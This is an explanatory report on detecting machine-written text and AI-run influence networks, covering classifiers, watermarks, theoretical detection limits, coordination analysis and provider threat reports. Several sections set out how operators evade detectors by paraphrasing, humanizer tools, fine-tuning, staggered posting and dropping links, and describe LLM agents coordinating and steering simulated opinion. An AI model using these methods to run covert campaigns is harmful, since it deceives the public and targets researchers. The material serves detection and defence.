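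Other detectors have done much worse on social media posts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 on single posts from the researchers' own collection but 0.714 on posts from an outside collection of bots. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector made for social media on posts about disasters. It flagged 39.0% of the machine-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a machine had written the post. Neither result concerns Pangram, but anyone who pastes a hostile post into a free detector should expect results closer to these than to Epoch AI's.

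Language affects both kinds of error. In a test on non-English text generated by models from 2023, Pangram's free, downloadable model missed 64% of the texts and Pangram 4 missed 29%. Visokay and colleagues set the free model to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. A false positive rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be badly wrong for another. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged text by non-native English writers more often than text by native ones.

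Translation is a particular problem when investigating foreign operations. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. A Chinese operator who uses a model to translate a post into English may escape detection, and the detector may give an unreliable result for a French campaigner who translates her own article the same way.

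A text written partly by a person and partly by a model has no single correct label. Dycke and colleagues counted a text as human if the model had produced less than half of it, and they counted Pangram's intermediate labels as AI flags. Some of the 15.5% of "human" texts that Pangram flagged did contain a model's words, so those flags were arguably right. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave the full "AI" label to essays from before ChatGPT, but that the false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. Anyone accusing a writer should therefore disregard "mixed" results, although this means missing many edited texts.

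A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars and Pangram's free model, which work in different ways, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. A second result therefore adds a lot when both detectors flag a text as machine-written. It adds less when both attribute a text to a person, because they tended to miss the same machine-written texts.

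### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that the company running a model deliberately adds to its choice of words, and anyone with the key can test for it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential method. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. This makes a green token more likely when several words would do, but rarely changes the choice when only one fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", so the text still reads naturally.

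The detector doesn't need access to the model. It recreates the lists for each token, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and G is the number of green ones. γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, so a writer who knows nothing about the lists would be expected to use γT green tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that number. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which would happen with about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

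For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token and assumes that half the vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.5. A 200-word statement in which 65% of the words are green has 130 green words, against an expected 100. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2, and the detector flags the statement.

A 25-word post with the same 65% share of green words would have 16.25 of them on average, against 12.5 expected in human text. The standard deviation is 2.5, so z = 3.75/2.5 = 1.5. About one human post in 15 would score at least that high by chance, so it would be unreasonable to flag a post on that score. At the same share, a text needs about 178 words to reach the threshold.

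A stronger watermark can be detected in much shorter texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance, which gives a z-score above 7. However, the more strongly the model favours green tokens, the more often it chooses one over a better token.

An investigator can also combine several posts from one account. Eight 25-word posts at 65% green contain 200 words and again give a z of 4.2. This works only if the posts don't repeat phrases. The same pair of words always gets the same colour, so a slogan that happens to be green would push up the score every time it appeared. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

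Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. For each token, the model draws several candidates and chooses between them in a tournament. Secret scoring functions, which depend on the preceding words, decide which candidate wins each round. The detector checks whether the words in a text score higher than would be expected by chance. Google DeepMind described the system in *Nature* in 2024 and reported a live trial on about 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary responses about equally. The watermark is weaker in short texts and in factual answers, where the model has few wordings to choose from.

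The biggest weakness of watermarks is their coverage. Google's detector recognises only text from models that carry Google's watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software that picks the tokens, and can leave the watermark out. A negative result is therefore hardly evidence of anything. A positive result is very strong evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text, and an investigator also learns from it who might hold the records.

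### Paraphrasing and fine-tuning

A watermark can survive light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if an adversary made the 200 most damaging token changes to a 1,000-token text, the z-score would still be about 6.3 under the strictest version of their method. A complete rewrite by a person or an unwatermarked model weakens the signal more, because it replaces most of the word choices that carried it.

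Evidence conflicts on how rewriting affects trained classifiers. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine-written passages through a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to seem human. Pangram still detected nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half in most genres. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores on machine-written academic texts largely disappeared after such rewriting. Both results may well be correct, since the tools and texts differed and the makers of detectors and humanizers keep updating their software.

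Pangram says its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not sell them because they wrongly flag more human writing. That is sensible for a product that teachers use on their students. For an investigator, it means a determined operator is more likely to evade detection than the headline accuracy suggests.

Asking a model to write in a different style makes its text somewhat harder to detect. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, the detector Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, can change its style more thoroughly than a request can, so it should make classifiers less reliable, particularly those that have learned only the model's default style. Anyone with the skills and computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model without its maker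 knowing.

### The limit on any detector

Detectors might improve, but models might also come to write so much like people that no detector could tell the difference. Sadasivan and colleagues worked out what would follow in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing. For any set of texts, such as all those containing the word "crucial", there is a probability that a machine text belongs to the set and a probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities that any set can give. It is 0 if models write exactly as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

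The bound follows from this definition. The texts that a detector flags are a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest share it can catch over every possible false positive rate gives the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Any detector that flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 21% of machine texts.

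The proof is sound, but models were nowhere near that point when Jabarian and Imas ran their tests. Pangram's lowest AUROC in any of their main categories was 0.9979, which is possible only if TV was at least about 0.93. Sadasivan and colleagues found that their estimates of TV fell as models became more advanced, and they expected detection to get harder. So far the trend is unclear. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 23 models and found no significant relationship between its miss rate and the models' release dates. One possible reason is that companies train chatbots to be clear and helpful, not to write like a randomly chosen member of the public.

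In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the bound applies to one sample at a time, and an investigator often has many. If machine and human writing differ at all, the differences add up over enough independent samples from the same source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the total variation distance between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

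To see how many posts this takes, suppose the only difference between machine and human posts is a turn of phrase that appears in 60% of machine posts and 40% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is then 0.2. The table applies the bound to accounts whose posts are either all human-written or all machine-written.

| Posts from the account | TV | Best possible AUROC | Most that a detector could catch at a 1% false positive rate |
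|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 97% |

The reply therefore works well against a spam account that posts all day, but much less well against an account that attacks a researcher five times in the week before a committee vote and then goes quiet. Even an account that posts once a day would take more than three months to produce 100 posts, and by then the vote would be over.

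The investigator could pool the posts of forty such accounts, but only after finding other evidence that one operator runs them all. Pooling also assumes that the detector's errors on different posts are independent. If a person's natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector will make the same mistake about most of their posts. Visokay and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the web, where false positives clustered on particular sites.

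### Honest people write with AI too

Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote the text. How much a positive result should count against a writer depends partly on how common innocent use is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages, and a third of pages entirely in English, contained text that a model had generated or edited. Russell and colleagues detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, and the newspapers rarely disclosed it. AI researchers also write with AI. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review.

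Detectors also cannot show why somebody used a model. Dycke and colleagues tested a rule that let writers use a model to polish their language but not to add new material. Pangram, a detector, flagged 60% of the sentences that the rule allowed. A campaigner writing in her second language and someone running a sock puppet account may ask the same chatbot for help and get similar prose.

Machine authorship matters more when it contradicts something the writer has claimed. If a news site tells readers that its own reporters write every article, a reliable positive result is evidence that the site is lying. Someone who writes to a senator usually makes no such claim, and the small-business owners in the earlier example had deceived nobody.

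## Can coordinated accounts be recognised when no two posts are alike?

Forty accounts that pose as unconnected strangers deceive people even if a person wrote every post. To find such networks, investigators compare accounts instead of judging each text separately. Language models have removed several of the easiest signs of coordination to spot, but the accounts in a campaign still serve a common purpose, and platforms still find many networks. Outsiders who can see only public posts find this harder, especially when a campaign posts rarely.

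### From bots to networks

Researchers first tried to detect bots one account at a time, using classifiers trained on accounts they had attracted with decoys or labelled by hand. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, point out that a coordinated account can look harmless on its own. Many people change their username, for example, but a group of accounts is unlikely to take turns with the same usernames by coincidence. One cluster of six Twitter accounts passed seven usernames around, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides.

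Bot detectors also miss accounts that people run by hand, and Pacheco and colleagues found people and likely bots working together in the same campaigns. Language models have since made automated accounts more convincing. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports that detectors trained on older bots became less accurate in BotSim, a 2025 simulation of a network of bots run by a language model.

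### The method, step by step

The method that Pacheco and colleagues describe has five main steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning something that coordinated accounts might have in common. It could be the links they share, the posts they repost, the order of their hashtags, their posting times, or near-identical text. The choice depends on a guess about how the campaign works.
2. Turn each account into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every link (or repost, or hashtag). Links that few people share get more weight. Accounts with very little activity drop out.
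3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Compare the results with what chance would produce, and keep only the strongest ties.
5. Read off the clusters of accounts that these ties connect, and inspect them by hand.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts are discussing the AI audit bill from the earlier example, and three of them have shared some of these links:

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
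|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper story | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Senator's statement | 100 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| First article attacking Dr Okafor | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second article attacking Dr Okafor | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |

The weight is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that shared the link. A common measure of similarity is the cosine:

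similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accounts' entries for link i. The result is 1 if the accounts shared exactly the same links and 0 if they had none in common.

A and B both shared the two attack articles, so the top of the fraction is 2×2 + 2×2 = 8. The two square roots are about 2.84 and 3, which gives a similarity of 0.94. B and C have only the senator's statement in common and score 0.32. A and C have only the newspaper story in common and score 0.03. A threshold of 0.9 leaves only the tie between A and B. If every link had the same weight, the three scores would be 0.67, 0.41 and 0.41, and the suspicious pair would stand out much less.

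Could A and B have matched by luck? If the ten accounts that shared each attack article were random draws from the thousand, there would be only about one chance in 250 that any two accounts had shared both. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation. (A real study would still want more than three links per account. Pacheco and colleagues required at least five images from each account when they compared pictures of the 2019 Hong Kong protests.)

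The method assumes that authentic users are fairly independent and treats a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. But A and B might be real users who post similarly because they read the same website, follow the same campaigner or are married to each other. The method also can't show whether coordination is secret.

Timing can make innocent explanations less likely. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind one timing test, which is that many people may share a link, but they are unlikely to keep doing so within a short time of one another unless they are coordinating. It also describes a search for accounts that spread propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group. The researchers linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance.

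### Rewording, staggering and dropping links

An operator can use a language model to give every account its own wording and style, and software to vary the posting times. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much this helps accounts avoid detection. They collected 1.07 million messages dated March to August 2025 from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts involving Gaza and Iran. The researchers then added invented campaigns to their copy of the data, so they knew which channels were fake.

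Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, with posts written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5. Each channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day, usually with four more that pushed a fictional claim, such as a story about a made-up relief group diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied the wording, timing, links and number of channels, and ran five detectors on the results. AUROC in this table measures how well a detector separates campaign channels from ordinary ones, and 0.5 again means random guessing.

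| What the detector compares | Campaign it catches | AUROC | Campaign it struggles with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | 1.00 | A new paraphrase for each channel | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without a link | Uninformative |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
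| Similar wording within six hours | Paraphrases that contain distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87 to 0.94 |

An operator can easily evade the first three detectors by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link.

The last detector does much better because a paraphrase keeps its meaning. It uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if one is in English and the other in Russian. For each pair of channels, the detector counts the matching posts and calculates

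w = c / √(n₁n₂)

where c is the number of matches and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts in the two channels. Without the division, large news channels would look the most suspicious, because they publish many similar posts about the same events. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

A campaign that posts little can escape detection partly because the formula gives its channels low scores. If a channel publishes 14 posts a day and all four of its campaign posts match those of its partners, each tie is 4/14 and the score is about 1.4. If only one of 11 posts is a campaign post, each tie is 1/11 and the score is about 0.45. In a week of real data, the median ordinary channel scored 0.14, but a tenth scored 0.44 or more, so a fake channel scoring 0.45 would not stand out.

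The tests showed the same thing. Despite the detector's AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would on average have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones as well. That is about four ordinary channels for every campaign channel, and campaign channels would probably be much rarer in a real investigation. In a debate with 10,000 ordinary accounts and 40 fake ones, the same error rates would produce 1,660 false alarms and 32 correct detections.

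The false alarms were also uneven across political groups. In the hardest campaign, the meaning-based detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these percentages are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the detectors tend to flag channels that relay the same sources. AI policy has similar communities on both sides, whose members read the same few newsletters and repeat the same arguments, so a detector might flag whichever side's reading was more uniform at the time.

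### What an operator can't reword

A campaign against a researcher has to keep posting about her or her work, however its accounts word their posts. The accounts also need an audience, and the easiest way to look popular is to promote one another.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, by Luca Luceri and others, tested whether agents would leave such traces without orders to coordinate. In the simulation, ten campaign agents were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, alongside forty ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. In the simplest version, the campaign agents didn't know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their reposts were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when the researchers told them who was on the team. One agent explained that it wanted to repost a message because "it has already gained engagement from several teammates".

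The researchers also compared which posts each pair of agents had reposted, using the cosine measure and weights similar to those in the example above. Average similarity was 0.11 for ordinary users, 0.28 for campaign agents who didn't know their teammates, and 0.35 for campaign agents who planned together. A shared goal was therefore enough to leave a detectable pattern. An investigator would probably find a smaller gap, because these campaign agents had almost the same instructions and weren't told to hide their connection, while each ordinary user had a separate profile.

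Accounts in a network can keep promoting one another even when every comment is new. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts, run from Israel, that Meta removed together with four pages. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that suited each post, so they didn't need to copy text. But they directed the comments at the network's own main accounts to make them look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

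An account's history can also help reveal coordination. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Russian operators took dormant Facebook pages, some of which had posted legitimate news for months, and renamed them all at the same time. Creation dates that cluster together can be just as revealing, as with the X accounts OpenAI investigated, which were all created in late 2025. An operator can avoid such a cluster by buying old accounts, and a burst of new accounts may have an innocent cause, such as a controversy that brings newcomers to a platform.

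Finally, every account connects through an internet address and a device, and many need a phone number. Meta can check whether accounts share addresses or devices, but outsiders can't. Careful operators try to avoid such overlaps. An Iranian network aimed at African countries, for example, used proxy servers and clean devices so that its accounts would have as little as possible in common.

### What simulations can show

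*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents can deliberately steer the beliefs of a whole population and that this would be very hard to detect. The researchers used language models to simulate 200 people with opinions based on those of real Reddit users, and had them discuss four topics for 50 rounds. They then repeated the discussions with 80 extra agents that always argued against the initial majority.

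The effects varied by topic. Opposition to capitalism ended at 35%, compared with 2% without the agents. On abortion, the side the agents argued for rose from 7.5% to 20%, while opposition to feminism stayed close to zero.

He and colleagues give four reasons why detection would be difficult:

- Machine-written posts look like human ones.
- The change in opinion can outlast the agents. When the agents left after 30 rounds, the result was about the same as if they had stayed to the end.
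- The same agents have very different effects on different topics, so a warning threshold set for one debate may fail in another.
- An operator can adjust the number of agents, how often they post and how they argue, so that each account's behaviour looks normal.

They conclude that platforms should stop relying on content and look instead for synchronised posting, unusual response times, odd patterns of connection and sudden changes in group opinion.

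The argument is plausible, but He and colleagues did not test any detector, so they have not measured how hard detection would be. Their main experiments also used 80 agents, more than a quarter of all participants, and on abortion, groups of 5 or 20 had no detectable effect. A real network that made up that large a share of participants would give investigators many accounts to compare.

A more worrying result of theirs is that, in a group of 50 simulated Reddit users, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share who took its side from 10% to 43%. Coordination detection would miss a lone account like this because there are no other accounts to match it with. In a field as small as AI policy, one well-placed account might reach most of the people who matter. But nobody has shown that real experts are as easy to persuade as simulated Reddit users.

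In a simulation, researchers know which accounts are fake. On a real platform, they usually rely on lists of accounts that the platform removed, which leave out every network the platform missed. A simulation also lets them change one thing at a time, such as the posting schedule, and see whether detection fails.

Simulated channels are a poor substitute for real ones, however. Besides adding fake channels to real data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 real channels. The simulation matched daily changes in attention to the conflict fairly well. But on the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, posts about the conflict rose to 2.2 times their usual level in the simulation and 10.6 times in reality.

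The simulated channels were also far too alike. By the meaning-based measure, a typical ordinary channel in the simulation looked about 40 times more coordinated than a real one. The detector had found one campaign perfectly in real data but could barely detect it in the simulation, where the AUROC fell to about 0.6. A success or failure rate from a fully simulated platform is therefore weak evidence about a real one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the gap could narrow if more ordinary people write with language models, because real posts may become more alike and hide campaigns better.

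None of these simulations included phone numbers, payments or internet addresses either. They tested what outsiders, including most journalists and targets, could learn from public activity, but not what a platform could find.

### The agent networks of 2026

Meta reports that all the influence networks it described in August 2026 used generative AI, for tasks ranging from making profile photos to automating the production of text and video. It says it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and that even AI cannot entirely mask these signals. This is good evidence that networks using AI can be detected, but weaker evidence that detection works well overall, because Meta can count only the networks it caught.

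Meta also needed information from OpenAI to find at least one network, the one behind the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI had investigated. The network had just 24 accounts and pages on Facebook and Instagram and about 200 followers on each service. A campaign against a few AI researchers could easily be that small.

The agent-run accounts that The New York Times described in September are the closest real counterpart to the simulations. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups. The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. They posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party.

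Meta describes an Iranian network that behaved the same way and had about 79,400 followers, so it is probably the same campaign. The network consisted of 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts that connected only through American and Canadian addresses. Meta says some of the content was AI-generated but does not say that agents ran the accounts. The public evidence that agents ran them comes from the officials and researchers who spoke to the Times.

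The Times also linked two campaigns to private Israeli companies. One of the companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that IntelEye's agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Real voters saw these comments from fake people, but the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse such models. Posting on both sides fits that explanation, but it also fits an attempt to inflame an argument or a demonstration for customers.

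Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts but that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at increasing engagement. Writing posts was easier for the company than getting usable accounts or drawing responses.

The crudeness the Times reported is somewhat reassuring about what agents could do in early 2026, but investigators find crude networks first. The same models can run a more careful campaign if the operator uses fewer accounts and has them post less. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users, and he expects such campaigns to become more common.

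### Activists who coordinate openly

A campaign group might email its members a link and suggested wording and ask them to post on the morning of a hearing about an AI bill. A trade association on the other side might do the same. Each group's members would share the same link, use similar text, post at similar times and promote one another. Any of the detectors above might correctly flag them as coordinated.

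*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* uses 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election, in which earlier researchers had identified coordinated accounts by keeping the top 1% of similarity scores. The paper calls these accounts coordinated but does not call them inauthentic, because the data could not show whether they were genuine. Pacheco and colleagues likewise say that their method detects coordination whether its purpose is malicious or benign.

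Before suggesting covert coordination, an investigator needs to check whether a public appeal, a newsletter or a template letter explains the whole pattern. Real members of a campaign also tend to have older posts on other subjects and acquaintances who can vouch for them. These signs are only moderately reliable, since an AI agent can invent a hobby and post about it for months, while a real person may open an account just to comment on one bill. The best evidence of deception is a false claim about identity, such as when an account claims to belong to a teacher at a local school but the school has no record of her.

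It also helps to compare suspicious accounts with those of other people who care about the same subject, not with random users. The same paper uses a collection of state-backed campaigns, each with a control group of accounts that used the same hashtags in the same period. A researcher investigating the forty accounts that attacked Dr Okafor could measure how similar the accounts of known opponents of the bill are to one another. If they resemble one another as much as the forty do, the similarity is no evidence of a covert network.

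Open coordination can still be abusive. Meta has a separate term, "brigading", for coordinated harassment meant to intimidate or silence people, often through repetitive messages or mass comments. Its definition doesn't require fake accounts. A hundred real activists who flood a researcher's inbox may be brigading, but calling them bots would be false and would give them a legitimate grievance.

Detection is hardest when a campaign mixes covert accounts with sincere people. Covert accounts can join a sincere campaign without the organisers' knowledge, or a covert network can invent a claim that sincere people then repeat. In the simulated Telegram, up to 15 ordinary channels per test repeated a fake campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector wrongly flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A real person who believed the accusation against Dr Okafor and kept repeating it could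 look much like one of the accounts that started it.

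## What can the companies that run the models see?

Outsiders can compare only published posts, but the provider of a language model also has the requests that produced them. Suppose the small-business owners who wrote to the senator and the operator who attacked Dr Okafor had all used the same chatbot. Their prose might look much alike, but the provider's records would show hundreds of customers who each pasted in one letter and asked for better grammar, and one customer who asked for posts in the voices of forty different people with the same grievance.

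A provider can examine a customer's prompts and uploaded files, the model's answers, the languages the customer uses, the phone number behind the account and the internet address it connects from. Anthropic says it may find an operation while people are still choosing targets and writing material, before a social network has anything to find. But it can't follow the material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public posts, press reports and other companies' data to learn what happened next. For example, it found a post by the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly, but it could not identify all the channels that carried a Bangladeshi operator's false news.

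### What operators tell the model

Operators have to tell the model what they want, and their explanations can be better evidence than anything they publish. A user in Kenya asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots commentary. The Bangladeshi operator, who wrote for supporters of the Awami League party, remarked that "no one knows the news is fake". OpenAI found people who posed as journalists on X and privately described their outlets as fronts for collecting intelligence. Such statements show whether somebody meant to deceive, which outsiders usually have to infer from behaviour.

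Some operators also say who they are. Three Iranian groups used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from, but then told Claude their locations, job titles and institutions. They also produced documents with official footers. Anthropic confirmed some of these people's roles from public sources and traced each group to a named state propaganda body.

Repeated instructions can connect accounts that seem separate. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but the operator's software, "fake_news_3.py", always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Members of an Iranian opposition network shared no account infrastructure, yet Anthropic found the same playbook in all their workspaces. An operator who gives every fake person a different style can defeat a detector that compares posts, but the instructions for producing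 those styles may barely change.

Providers can also see requests that their models refuse. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead. Anyone monitoring only published material would have missed the original plan. If someone tried to fabricate an accusation against an AI researcher, a provider might know about the attempt before the researcher did.

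Providers sometimes rely on evidence from outside their own records. Anthropic started the Central African investigation after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence networks, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. It connected LKM Company's 70 news sites mainly through evidence outside the chatbot. LKM had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites through a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, a pattern that an attentive outsider could have spotted.

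### "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI's June 2026 report covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users in both groups wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and used VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. These clues are weak on their own, because millions of people outside China write in Simplified Chinese and many people use VPNs.

For posts about electricity bills, the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to have electricity available in the future. They told it to base the strips on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X posted the strips with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to genuine news stories.

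The same operators asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. These requests are stronger evidence of a link to China than the language of the prompts. An American who objects to a local data centre has no obvious reason to harass Chinese dissidents, but a contractor for Chinese officials might do both jobs.

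The operators revealed even more when they had ChatGPT write and polish reports on their work, including one about how to operate on Facebook. That report recommended believable personas with everyday interests, paid advertisements, and tests of different topics and audiences. It also covered backup accounts and ways to keep the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

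OpenAI concluded that the people behind the campaign were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It doesn't name the company or explain how it identified the clients. Without OpenAI's records, an investigator would have had little evidence beyond some suspicious X accounts complaining about electricity prices.

### "Tech and Tariffs"

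In the second campaign, the operators asked for comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs and technology policy to dominate other countries. They said the cartoons could show President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They often specified the number of comments, a character limit and a colloquial tone. They wanted text in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. They also asked for material that harassed Chinese dissidents and repeated antisemitic claims.

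Their other requests resembled police work. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks to public opinion from protests, school bullying, crowds in Shanghai and traffic enforcement, and to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but not about collecting it. One user told ChatGPT to write whatever would benefit China. OpenAI inferred that the work likely served the Chinese Communist Party's interests.

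OpenAI couldn't match its records to the X accounts that complained about compromised ChatGPT data. To connect them to this campaign, it worked outwards from a post that it could match:

1. One of the banned ChatGPT users had generated a post about American intelligence agencies supposedly hacking mobile networks. OpenAI found this post on X.
2. Accounts that complained about ChatGPT had reposted it. They had also repeatedly amplified other accounts in the campaign.
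3. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post. OpenAI checked every account that quoted it, and all of them appeared fake.

The third observation is the most persuasive. If hundreds of real people had quoted the post, a few fake accounts among them would have meant little. The reposts are weaker evidence, since anyone can repost anything. Another explanation for the whole pattern is that a business renting out fake accounts had two customers, one attacking American tariffs and the other OpenAI. OpenAI judged only that the accounts were "likely" part of the same operation.

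One account in the campaign had posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI said the overlap was not enough to establish a link, but thought it added to the impression of a wider network.

| Conclusion in the June report | Evidence described | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups of ChatGPT users were in China | Language, VPNs and the subjects of their requests | Likely |
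| The data-centre operators worked for a private company with provincial government clients | Work reports, but no explanation of how they identified the clients | Likely |
| The tariff operators served the Communist Party's interests | Police vocabulary and instructions to benefit China | Likely, with the institution unknown |
| The accounts attacking ChatGPT belonged to the tariff network | Reposts, a shared quotation and similar creation dates | Likely |
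| The tariff network was part of an earlier operation | Shared images of Marcos | Not established |
| Either campaign reached a substantial real audience | Little or no visible engagement | No evidence that it did |

OpenAI's account of the motive is less convincing than its account of the network. OpenAI points out that the attacks on ChatGPT coincided with a new American tariff and followed a Chinese Communist Party meeting that gave AI a higher priority. It also compares them with a Chinese campaign in 2022 against Lynas and other companies that threatened China's dominance in rare earths, metals used in electronics. The timing and the earlier campaign make it plausible that Chinese officials wanted to damage OpenAI, but they aren't evidence that anyone ordered these posts.

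### From a few posts to a false institution

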